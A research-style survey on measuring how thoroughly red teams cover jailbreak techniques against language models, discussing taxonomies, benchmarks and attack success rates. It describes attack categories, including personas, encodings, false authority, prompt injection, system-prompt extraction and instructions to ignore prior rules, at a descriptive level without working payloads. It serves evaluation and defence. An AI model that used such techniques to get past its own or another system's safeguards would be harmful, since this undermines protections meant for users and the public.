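# Breaking jailbreaks into components to measure red-team coverage

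## What jailbreak components are and what coverage can mean

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give help that its safeguards should have refused. There are mostly two kinds of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse requests for things like weapons instructions or working malware, and companies that host models usually also run separate filters on inputs and outputs. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with permission to find its weaknesses. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, distinguishes red teaming from hacking on the ground that red teaming is a controlled process, typically run by the developer.

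Attackers usually build a jailbreak from several known techniques, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an encoding that disguises the request, or a false claim of authority. There are too many possible combinations for any red team to try them all. Anyone who reads that a model withstood a red team's attacks therefore needs to know what share of the combinations the team tried. Two commonly reported figures, the number of prompts and their success rate, are poor guides to this.

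### What prompt counts and success rates leave out

A test set can contain a thousand prompts and still cover only one technique, if every prompt is a rewording of it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) studied prompt injection, a related attack in which text planted in an email or web page hijacks a model that reads it. It sorted the attack templates in published test sets into six classes by how the attacker had built the text. One set of 2,000 templates used two of the six classes, while another with only 20 templates used all six.

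The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful help requested. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually give the share of harmful requests that got through, which depends heavily on how many tries each request had. One study compared its own best-of-392 results with a rival method's single response. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of getting through on any one try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of getting through at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also sent 160 requests containing no jailbreak technique to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Many of the requests were mild enough that answering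 them broke no sensible policy, so the result is weak evidence that the model was dangerous, but it is good evidence that a red team can report a very high success rate without testing any jailbreak technique.

A low rate is no easier to interpret, since the team may have chosen techniques that the model already resisted. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, write the problem as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of attack scenarios that a model survives against the best attacker who may use only techniques of class c. One working technique is enough to break a model, so its robustness is the minimum of R_c over all classes C. A red team that tried only some of the classes, S, has measured the minimum over S, and

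min over S of R_c ≥ min over C of R_c.

Leaving out classes of attack can only make the model look more robust than it is. The overestimate can be large even when the attacker is persistent. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the testers confined the attacker to a single technique. The general attacker had apparently not used that technique to its full effect.

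A higher success rate can also come with less variety. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system for AI agents and reports the range of vulnerabilities found alongside the success rate. According to the figures Damianakis and Psounis quote from it, a search that only refined attacks that had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only looked for new attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. Among the defences compared, PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most but removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON. None of the defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

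### Primitives, composites and variants

Counting techniques instead of prompts requires names for the parts of an attack. Much of the vocabulary comes from Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. They call one reusable attack technique a primitive, and a combination of two or more primitives a composite. A composite leaves parameters open, such as the exact encoding or the wording of the persona. Once the attacker has fixed them all, the result is a variant, which a tester can run and score.

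Primitives play different roles within an attack:

- A core strategy carries the harmful request and can work as an attack by itself. A fictional document with the request embedded in it is one type.
- An augmentation strengthens the attack without carrying the request, as a persona or a claim of false authority does.
- A transformation changes the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning text into an image. The filters may then miss it, or the model may have had little safety training on that form.
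- A follow-up is a further message, sent after the model's first response, such as a general request for more detail.

These roles restrict which combinations make sense. A prompt with an augmentation but no core strategy contains no harmful request. Timm and colleagues also allow at most one transformation per variant, because stacking them tends to produce prompts the model cannot parse. An accurate count of the possible combinations has to exclude these cases.

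The attacker goal is the harmful request itself, as distinct from the technique used to deliver it. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) treats the two as independent dimensions, since one technique can serve many harms and vice versa. A red team that tries the same persona on requests about malware, fraud and poisons has tested three kinds of harm but only one technique. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by sending each of 264 harmful requests, drawn from eleven hazard categories, both plainly and in jailbroken form, so that a change in the model's behaviour reflects the technique and not the request. A variant that works on most of the attacker goals in a domain is a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75%.

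Attacks also differ in whether they react to the target. An attacker plans a static attack entirely in advance, but revises a dynamic attack based on the target's responses. Timm and colleagues class a prompt as static even if another language model rewrote it once, provided that model didn't see how the target responded. They also class a follow-up with fixed wording as static. A program that revises its prompt after each refusal is carrying out a dynamic attack.

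To measure coverage, a team can list its static attacks beforehand and check them off. A dynamic attack may switch techniques as it runs, so somebody has to label its prompts afterwards to find out what it tried. Static lists can also greatly understate what a patient attacker can achieve. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the twelve.

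### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated set of techniques, or of combinations of techniques, that a test campaign has tried. Some researchers count only the techniques that succeeded at least once, which can give a much lower figure.

Suppose a catalogue lists six primitives, A to F, and any two can combine, which gives 15 possible pairs. One red team writes 1,000 prompts. Of these, 800 combine A with B, and 720 of those succeed. Another 100 combine C with D and 100 combine E with F, and all 200 fail. A second red team writes 60 prompts against the same model, ten for each of the six pairs that A, B, C and D can form. A with B succeeds nine times, B with D twice and A with C once. The other three pairs never succeed.

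| | Large campaign | Small campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 60 |
| Attack success rate | 72% | 20% |
| Techniques tried | 6 of 6 (100%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Pairs tried | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Techniques that succeeded at least once | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The large campaign's team could truthfully say it had covered every technique in the catalogue. But it would have concluded that C and D are harmless, because it only tried them with each other. The small campaign's team found otherwise with a fraction of the prompts, but learned nothing about E or F. Neither team tried any of the 20 possible three-technique combinations.

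C succeeded only in combination with A, and A alone may have been enough. C counts as covered if every technique in a successful attack gets credit, but it may not if a technique has to add something to its partner. Damianakis and Psounis count a technique as covered once at least one attack using it has worked. They avoid the question of credit by putting a single sub-technique in each attack, which leaves combinations for later work.

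The shares of techniques and pairs tried depend only on the red team, but the share that succeeded also depends on the target model. If the model resisted every attack, that share would be zero no matter how thorough the testers were, so it should be reported with the other two.

Some writers use "coverage" for a set of requests instead of a set of techniques. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, define union coverage as the share of harmful requests that at least one tested variant broke. They ran PAIR, a dynamic attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt for another, in three persuasive styles and at three conversation lengths. Against the open model Mistral-7B, the nine variants broke 39.7% of the requests on average and the best broke 69%, but the three styles at the greatest length together broke 88%. Different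 variants evidently break different requests, which is a good reason to run several. But union coverage can reach 100% even when only one technique is tested. In a further experiment on Mistral-7B, they ran 36 settings of one encoding technique. The best setting broke 81% of the requests, and the 36 together broke all of them.

### What a useful list of parts must allow

Every technique or combination figure in the example depends on the catalogue that supplies the six primitives, and a poor catalogue makes the fractions meaningless. A good catalogue must at least let different people find the same parts in the same attack. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 injection templates and checked a sample of 300 against labels that one of them had assigned blind. Agreement was 0.97 for the six broad classes and 0.92 for the 34 narrower techniques, where 1 is perfect. That is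 high, but the human labeller had helped devise the scheme, and people new to it might agree less.

It must also be possible to separate an attack into components and recombine them. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues assign each attack only to its dominant mechanism. This simplifies counting, but an attack that combines three techniques is recorded as one. Damianakis and Psounis instead label the shortest stretch of text that does a particular job, so one attack can carry several labels, which is necessary for studying combinations. Recombination also requires each entry to be concrete enough to write a new attack from, such as "a claim of false authority" rather than "manipulation".

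Coverage also depends on the level of detail. The MLCommons scheme has eight categories, which divide into seventeen narrower mechanisms. The benchmark includes at least one attack from every category, so it covers 100% of the categories. But it has only twelve attacks, each assigned to one mechanism, so it can cover at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms, or 71%. A coverage claim therefore can't be checked unless it states the level. Mixing levels, such as by listing role-play in general alongside one particular cipher, means counting broad and narrow components as if they were equivalent.

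### Sorting attacks by cause

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early attempt to classify jailbreaks by why they work, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. Developers first train a model to predict text, and then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Under "competing objectives", the attacker writes a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the model's other training, for example by imposing innocent-looking rules on the answer that leave little room to refuse. Under "mismatched generalisation", the attacker exploits the fact that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the original training on text, so the model can understand a request in an encoding or an unusual format without having learned to refuse it.

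Wei and colleagues tested the account by building attacks from it and running them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models of spring 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 that came from the developers' own red-teaming. Controls support competing objectives in particular. When the researchers reversed the rules they had imposed on the answer, the attack produced no harmful help on any request. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct, because the researchers could not inspect the safety training data and had to argue that it probably contained few encoded requests. They concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, since the conflict lies in what developers train models to do.

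The account has lasted as an explanation, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the same two causes. But two causes are far too coarse a basis for measuring coverage, because one prompt for each would score 100%. Later schemes add categories or divide attacks differently. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both causes, adds a general lack of robustness as a third, and has a separate class for attacks that mix them. Lin and colleagues sort attacks by the capability they exploit, such as completing a text or following instructions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) arranges techniques in a hierarchy of mechanisms and refines it with the results of a red-teaming contest.

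The 2023 account also suggests why combinations might matter. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalisation and proposes that techniques that fail individually against a model can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. If so, a red team could try every primitive in its catalogue separately, see each one fail, and still miss the attacks that work.

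## Catalogues of attacks drawn from the literature

Most lists of jailbreak techniques are made by collecting, sorting and naming published attacks. Computer security has a longer tradition of such catalogues. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains several: CAPEC lists general patterns of attack on software, ATT&CK lists techniques that real intruders have used in computer networks, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Security teams use ATT&CK to score their coverage, and MITRE's advice on reading those scores applies to jailbreaks with little change.

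### What a filled cell proves

ATT&CK is a grid in which each column is a tactic, or goal, such as obtaining passwords, and each cell is a technique for reaching that goal. Each technique has many procedures, which Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean* (2026) describes as the exact tools, commands and variations an attacker used in a particular campaign. A technique is roughly what jailbreak researchers call a primitive, and a procedure is that primitive with every detail fixed.

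Teams colour in the grid to show what they can detect. MITRE's *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (2021) advises starting with a single technique and checking whether any existing alert would catch it. A team might colour the cell orange once it has one detection rule, since one rule is rarely enough, and green once it has refined that rule or added others. MITRE warns that even then "green doesn't mean done", because no team can be sure of catching every use of a technique.

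So far the team has only read its own rules, but MITRE recommends running tests too. In MITRE's worked example, a team wants to know whether it would notice an intruder searching for shared network folders. A public library of tests offers three ways to imitate this, and the team runs one. No alert appears, because the machine wasn't exporting its logs properly. The team fixes the fault and can now detect that procedure, but it still doesn't know whether it would detect the other two. *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, from the research firm Forrester, concludes more generally that detecting one instance of a technique doesn't indicate how a defence will do against any other variation.

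Similarly, a red team that ticks off "persona" after a model resists one persona has learned only that one wording failed against one version of the model. MITRE also points out that changes to a network can undo defences that worked when the team tested them, and advises periodic spot checks. Developers change their models often, so ticks on a jailbreak grid presumably go out of date at least as fast.

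ATT&CK has no cells for combinations of techniques. MITRE's testing tool, CALDERA, can chain several techniques in one exercise, but that exercise fills the same cells as testing each technique separately.

MITRE doesn't expect teams to fill the whole grid. It suggests comparing the techniques a red team's tools can perform with those a particular group of attackers has used, and starting with the techniques that appear in both. This narrows all known techniques to a shorter list that matters to the organisation. A similar list for jailbreaks would require records of what attackers do, but the large catalogues so far come from research papers.

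### A catalogue built from 932 papers

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built the largest of these catalogues in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) and used it to audit public benchmarks. They took 932 papers published between early 2023 and the first half of 2026 from a database kept by the testing company Promptfoo. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every attack on a model already in use, leaving out attacks that tamper with training. This produced 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 of the papers.

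Many of the attacks collected from the literature were the same attack under different names. One method, an automated search for a string of characters that breaks safeguards when added to a request, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. Merging the duplicates, partly by hand, left 2,521 distinct groups. A red team that counted names rather than groups would greatly overstate how many techniques it had tried.

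The team sorted the groups into a tree with 507 leaves, the narrowest categories. Of these, 316 are types of jailbreak, and 77 are methods for generating attacks, such as the automated search above. The team used Gemini to assign about 95% of the groups to leaves and simple name matching to assign the rest. They checked the 161 groups that didn't fit any leaf by hand, found that most weren't attacks or were out of scope, and dropped all 161.

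Only 401 of the 507 leaves contain an attack from the papers. The team added the other 106 from the wider security literature and its own reasoning about what attackers might do. Including them makes sense in a search for gaps, but a fifth of the list therefore depends on the team's judgment about which possible attacks deserve a separate entry.

The catalogue is closer to a list of published attacks than to a list of reusable primitives, and it leaves out some of the parts that a red team would want to combine. The instructions to Gemini excluded components that are not attacks on their own, such as ciphers and encodings, unless a paper presented them as attacks. Hybrid and composite jailbreaks share one of the catalogue's 316 leaves.

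For the audit, Iyer and colleagues placed every leaf in a matrix with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets: getting harmful output past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting private information, and disrupting the service. The columns group attacks by the defence they get around. An attack belongs under obfuscation, for example, if a model that could decode every disguise would have stopped it. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid safeguards built for text, indirect injection hides instructions in outside data, and attacks on model internals interfere with the network's internal workings.

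The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. Bold marks the cells that at least one of the audited benchmarks tests.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Information extraction | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
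| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark with 18 attack methods, covers the four bold cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents that use tools, cover the two under indirect injection. Together the three cover 6 of 24 cells, or 25%. In Iyer and colleagues' mapping, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells and only HarmBench has no overlap with the others, although they write that the three have no cells in common. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) added no new cells.

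No benchmark tests anything in the service disruption row or the model internals column, although researchers have published effective attacks in both. One attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens, the units of text that users pay for, while still answering correctly. A benchmark that only checks for harmful text would count those answers as safe.

### Why the same tests cover 25% or 81%

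Iyer and colleagues mention that the same benchmarks could also be scored by counting leaves. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0), or 81% of the catalogue. They prefer the 25% figure because, they argue, counting leaves treats research attention as a measure of danger. Safety bypass has 377 leaves because researchers have written so much about it, and service disruption may have only 27 because they have neglected it.

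Counting cells has a similar problem to counting leaves. It gives obfuscation for safety bypass, which has 125 leaves, the same weight as obfuscation for service disruption, which has one, and the audit doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous. Several other denominators for coverage are just as defensible.

| What the team counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
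| All cells, excluding those HarmBench covers only partially | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Cells that contain at least one leaf | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Cells in the safety bypass row | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| All leaves, crediting every leaf in a covered cell | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Leaves in HarmBench's four cells, crediting only methods it runs | at most 18 of 364 | 5% |

The 81% leaf-weighted score counts all 364 leaves in HarmBench's four cells as covered, but HarmBench's 18 attack methods can match at most 18 leaves (last row). The green ATT&CK cell has the same problem, because one procedure counts as covering everything in the cell.

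A red team interested only in jailbreaks could reasonably use the safety bypass row and report 67%. A company running an AI agent for its customers would also need the other rows, which are almost empty. The right denominator depends on what the reader wants to protect, and a team should choose it before running the tests so that it can't pick whichever figure looks best.

The named gaps are more robust than the percentages. Merging or splitting columns would change the 25% figure, as Iyer and colleagues note, but the service disruption row would still have no benchmarks.

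The covered cell for extracting information by indirect injection has no leaves in the catalogue. The stated reason is a gap in the source papers, but InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases of this kind. Researchers have evidently studied these attacks, so the cell is probably empty because of how the catalogue classifies them.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Two experts checked Gemini's sorting by reviewing 200 of its assignments. The reported accuracy was 92.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 95.0%. Twelve of the 16 errors were minor, because Gemini had chosen the right branch of the tree but the wrong leaf.

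The experts agreed less when each had to choose the label. Working separately, they picked the same leaf for 70.4% of 115 attacks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for leaves and 0.84 for the 24 cells. In most disagreements over leaves, one expert accepted Gemini's choice while the other wanted a more specific label. One expert accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other only 72%, so the headline accuracy depends a good deal on how strict the checker is.

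Iyer and colleagues also gave the 200 attacks to a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same instructions. It chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5% of them, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63.0%. The two models most often differed over whether an attack worked by persuasion or by obfuscation. These disagreements don't affect the benchmark audit, because they placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation. But if a red team used a model to place its own attacks on the matrix, switching models could move about one in five to a different cell.

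Broader categories make agreement easier but hide more detail. Even so, 60 leaf categories each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for doctored images, contains 126. A tick against that leaf could mean that a team tried only one of them.

Gemini also missed some attacks. An expert reviewed 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to count, and Gemini had extracted 76 of them. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, so the catalogue is probably least complete for obscure techniques, which a red team is also least likely to think of unaided.

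The choice of papers is another weakness, though perhaps a smaller one. An independent survey cited 26 attack papers that should have qualified for the Promptfoo database, but only eight were among the 932 papers. The techniques from the other 18 had still entered the catalogue because later papers discussed them. This is reassuring about attacks that other researchers cite, but it is little evidence that the catalogue includes attacks nobody else has cited.

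### How many published attacks are new

A red team could treat a catalogue as nearly complete if researchers had stopped finding new kinds of attack. Iyer and colleagues tried to measure whether they had by counting how often a paper introduced an attack as its own. This was the case for 1,173 of the 6,366 mentions, or 18.4%. The rate fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to 14.7% a year later, then rose to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. They conclude that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy.

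They advise caution, mainly because Gemini missed some attacks. If it tends to miss unfamiliar ones, it will undercount new attacks, and the field will look more mature than it is. The rise in the rate since late 2024 counts against this explanation. So does the fact that a paper usually describes its own new attack prominently, which means Gemini should rarely miss it. But they can't rule the explanation out, and they call 18% an apparent rate.

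The rate is also doubtful because it counts mentions, so every paper that discusses ten old attacks alongside one new one pulls it down. Counting each attack once gives a much higher rate, with 1,133 of the 2,521 groups (45%) new in one of the papers. Iyer and colleagues treat that number as an upper bound because they could correct a false claim of novelty only when another paper contradicted it.

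The other problem is that a new attack may not be a new type of attack. Forty of the attacks that papers introduced as new went into the existing leaf for doctored images. So neither 18% nor 45% is the chance that the next attack will use a technique missing from the catalogue. Estimating that chance requires statistical methods designed for unseen types.

### A smaller taxonomy with stricter rules

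MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, has built a much smaller catalogue. Its first jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, came out in October 2025. MLCommons reported that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings. But the benchmark grouped its attacks under loose descriptive labels, so users could not easily tell which kinds a model resisted. When it announced version 0.7, a method rather than a benchmark, MLCommons (2026) argued that such informal collections make coverage claims hard to justify to auditors and regulators.

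Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out the new taxonomy. It covers attacks that consist of a single message and sorts them by how the message works. There are four families:

- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
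- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or play a role.
- Composition and ordering arranges harmful and innocent text so that the harmful part gets through.

The taxonomy divides attacks into eight categories and seventeen leaves. The team collected attacks from the literature and from practitioners, drafted a tree, and revised it until every attack fitted exactly one leaf and every leaf had a real example. Because the team revised the taxonomy to fit these attacks, the fit is no evidence that it covers attacks the team did not collect.

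Maple and colleagues count each attack only under its dominant mechanism, and this rule shaped their whole taxonomy. They exclude prompts with no clearly dominant mechanism, leaving them to later versions.

### What the MLCommons benchmark found

Version 1.0 puts this taxonomy to use. Maple and colleagues ran their 264 paired requests on eight models and report the difference between the plain and jailbroken versions as the Resilience Gap, a measure that Goel, Parrish and colleagues, in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, introduced:

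Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack.

The gap between how often a model answers harmful requests under attack and how often it answers them when asked plainly separates the effect of the attack from weaknesses the model already had. A model that answers 30% of harmful requests when asked plainly and 32% under attack has poor safeguards, but the jailbreaks add only two percentage points.

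To choose the requests, the team ran about 12,000 public test prompts on twelve models. For each of the eleven types of harm, they kept prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely but most others had handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 that were clear and easy to convert into jailbreaks. All eight models under test have open weights and were among the most downloaded of their size. Three have at most 31 billion parameters and five are larger.

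The team implemented twelve attacks, tried each with a range of published settings on separate prompts, and kept the settings that worked best. They reported only eleven because their automated judge, a group of language models that decides whether each response is unsafe, could not assess one attack properly. That was the only attack in its category, so the reported results cover seven of the eight categories and at most 11 of the 17 leaves (65%). Coverage can therefore shrink after testing if a team cannot reliably score the attacks it ran.

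Across the eight models, unsafe responses rose from an average of 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that it averaged close to zero for the five larger ones.

The effect also varied by type of harm. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 1.56% to 16.67% for requests about violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for those about weapons of mass harm. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks can remove the most refusal behaviour on requests that models otherwise refuse most reliably.

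Attacks based on role-play and templates were the most successful, with 35.7% unsafe responses on average, followed by those that wrapped the request in a structured format, with 32.8%. Four other categories scored between 12.0% and 14.9%. The overall figure of 18.65% therefore depends on the share of attacks in each category. With the same models and categories but more role-play attacks in the mix, it would probably have been higher. The choice of taxonomy influences these shares, so it affects the headline success rate as well as the coverage.

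Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. A model may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains, it may not understand a disguised request, or the judge may not understand a disguised answer. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters because if the model didn't understand the prompt, the test didn't measure its safeguards, even though the technique counts as covered.

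MLCommons does not publish which attacks it used, to keep developers from training against them and to avoid helping attackers. Auditors can see the details under controlled conditions, but no one else can verify the coverage.

### Errors by the automated judge

Maple and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by comparing its decisions with human labels on a set of responses to jailbreaks. The judge misclassified 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. They accepted many false alarms to miss fewer unsafe responses, and say the benchmark's absolute rates should not be read as precise estimates.

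In fact the error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If p is the true share of unsafe responses, a judge with these error rates would flag

0.836p + 0.379(1 − p)

of all responses. This is at least 37.9% for any value of p, even if every response is safe. The benchmark reported 18.65% under attack, and solving for p gives an impossible −42%. The judge must have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the calibration set. Perhaps most of the benchmark responses were plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Whatever the reason, the judge's actual error rate on the benchmark is unknown.

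The 859 human labels are also limited. They cover responses to 15 requests and ten attacks, and exclude two attacks added to the benchmark later. Nine people labelled an initial 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (reliability 0.88), but only one person labelled the rest.

Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough to rank models, since the same judge scores them all. They acknowledge that its errors may differ between attacks and models, and so might not cancel out. A gap of a few points in either direction could therefore come from the judge, including the 3.3 points reported for GPT-OSS 120B. The gap of about 21 points for the smaller models is harder to attribute to the judge, although it comes from only three models.

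### One label or several

Maple and colleagues argue for one leaf per attack mainly because it makes results reproducible. Two organisations that label the same prompts should get the same counts, so that others can compare their results. If a prompt can belong to several categories, it may count more than once and inflate the coverage figure. Success rates for each category also become harder to interpret, because a success under "persona" may be due more to an encoding in the same prompt. And auditors need a clear rule for deciding which category an attack counts towards.

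These advantages matter for a benchmark that has to compare models from one year to the next, but the one-leaf rule has a serious drawback for anyone studying combinations. Suppose ten prompts each use a persona and an encoding, with the persona dominant in all ten. Under the one-leaf rule, the count is ten personas and no encodings, and a reader would conclude that nobody had tested an encoding. Recording both labels gives a count of ten for each. The total is then twenty labels for ten prompts, the inflation that worries Maple and colleagues, but it misleads only readers who mistake the number of labels for the number of prompts.

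A single label per attack does not guarantee agreement either. Iyer and colleagues also allowed only one leaf per attack, and their experts still disagreed on about 30% of leaves. Sixteen of the 34 disagreements also changed the cell, and Iyer and colleagues describe these attacks as genuinely ambiguous and spanning cell boundaries. Damianakis and Psounis allowed several labels per attack and reached a higher agreement of 0.92. The comparison is loose because their 34 techniques are much easier to tell apart than 507 leaves, but it suggests that clear definitions matter more for reproducibility than the number of labels. Using a single label also requires people to decide which technique dominates, and they can disagree about that.

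The Palo Alto matrix allows each attack only one cell, which can hide attacks that combine methods. Two of its five empty cells are for attacks that would have to defeat two defences at once. One of these is for attacks that plant instructions in outside data to get harmful output past safety training. Iyer and colleagues say such attacks exist and typically put persuasion or obfuscation inside the planted text. These attacks are listed in other cells, so this one is empty even though a red team could find working combinations there.

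A benchmark could record every technique in a prompt and mark one as dominant. The dominant labels would still allow comparison between releases, and the full set would show which pairs of techniques the testers had tried. Neither catalogue does this, so neither can be used to count the pairs covered. Attacks recorded in a red-teaming contest, such as the one behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, can be labelled with every technique they use.

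## Which techniques appear together in recorded attacks

Once every technique in each recorded attack is labeled, researchers can count how often two techniques appear together. If they also know which attacks worked, they can count how often attacks that combined the two succeeded.

### The Sapienza challenge

*Guarding the Guardrails* recruited 48 students from a Master's course on AI and robotics at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had a two-hour session to attack Minerva-7B, a small open model that Sapienza researchers had trained on Italian and English text. Most of the students wrote in Italian.

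The organisers divided the students into groups and gave each group tasks from one of three areas. There were nine tasks in all:

- Attacks on data meant getting the model to show gender bias, show ethnic bias or violate someone's privacy.
- Attacks on the model meant getting it to help with physical harm, help with other harm or state falsehoods.
- Attacks on infrastructure meant getting it to break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), reveal a hidden word or disclose the prompt itself.

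The paper does not describe a system for scoring the players. The session produced 1,364 conversations with about three attacking messages each, and the attack succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%). About half of the successes (94) were attacks on infrastructure, which produced no harmful help and so would not usually count as jailbreaks.

The team labelled the conversations by hand, using a taxonomy of 50 techniques in seven families based on earlier taxonomies and the students' own attacks. A conversation could have several labels, so the rows below add up to more than 1,364.

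| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story or harmless-looking context | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets the model's instructions against each other | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with long or complicated tasks | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argues, pleads, threatens or cites authority | 250 | 14.4% |
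| Data poisoning | Prepares the ground with false premises, examples or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in a special, unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

Another 51 conversations relied mainly on strings that other researchers had found by automated search, and 23.5% of those succeeded.

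Students mostly combined techniques. Role play was the most common technique in combinations, appearing 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the role was a fictional AI. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions appeared 244 times, and presenting the request in a harmless context appeared 240 times. Harmless contexts were also the most common technique used alone, but in only 51 conversations.

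The team reports no measure of agreement between labellers, so it's unknown whether a second person would label these conversations in the same way. The nearest thing to a check is an experiment that asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in the 91 successful attacks that weren't on infrastructure. Even with the taxonomy in its prompt, GPT-5 found on average only 26% of the families and 20% of the second-level techniques that the human labels listed. This isn't a fair test of the labels, because the prompt asked only for techniques likely to make the model comply, and GPT-5 may have left out others that it noticed.

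### How one easy task skewed the success rates

The students succeeded in 48% of their attempts to make the model break the arbitrary rule, compared with 13.6% overall. Perhaps this was because the rule existed only in the system prompt and the model had no safety training to back it up.

An easy task inflates the overall success rates of the techniques students used on it most often. Suppose two techniques each succeed 48% of the time on the easy task and 10% of the time on the others. If students use the first on the easy task in 40 of 100 conversations, it will succeed about 25% of the time overall. If they use the second there in only 5 of 100, it will succeed about 12% of the time. The first technique's overall rate is about twice as high only because students used it more often on the easy task.

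The choice of tasks seems to affect how the technique families rank in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Its project page gives separate rates for four tasks: the two harm tasks, the hidden word and the system prompt. Restricting the data to these tasks lowers the success rate of six of the seven families and changes their order. Privilege escalation moves from sixth place to second, while persuasion falls from first place to a tie for third. These figures are rough, because the page reports 1,398 conversations and the paper reports 1,364. The page also gives an overall success rate of 19.5% for the four tasks, which is hard to reconcile with rates below 15% for every family.

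The easy arbitrary-rule task also affected the ranking of combinations. One well-known family of ready-made persona prompts, which combine fiction with goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (31.8%). Students used these prompts only on the same four tasks, so the easy task did not raise their success rate. When the team excluded that task, this family became the most effective combination.

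### Whether combining techniques helped

The most effective pair of techniques, both from the goal-conflict family, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) cites this pair as part of the evidence that attackers succeed by recombining components, but the numbers give little support for that claim.

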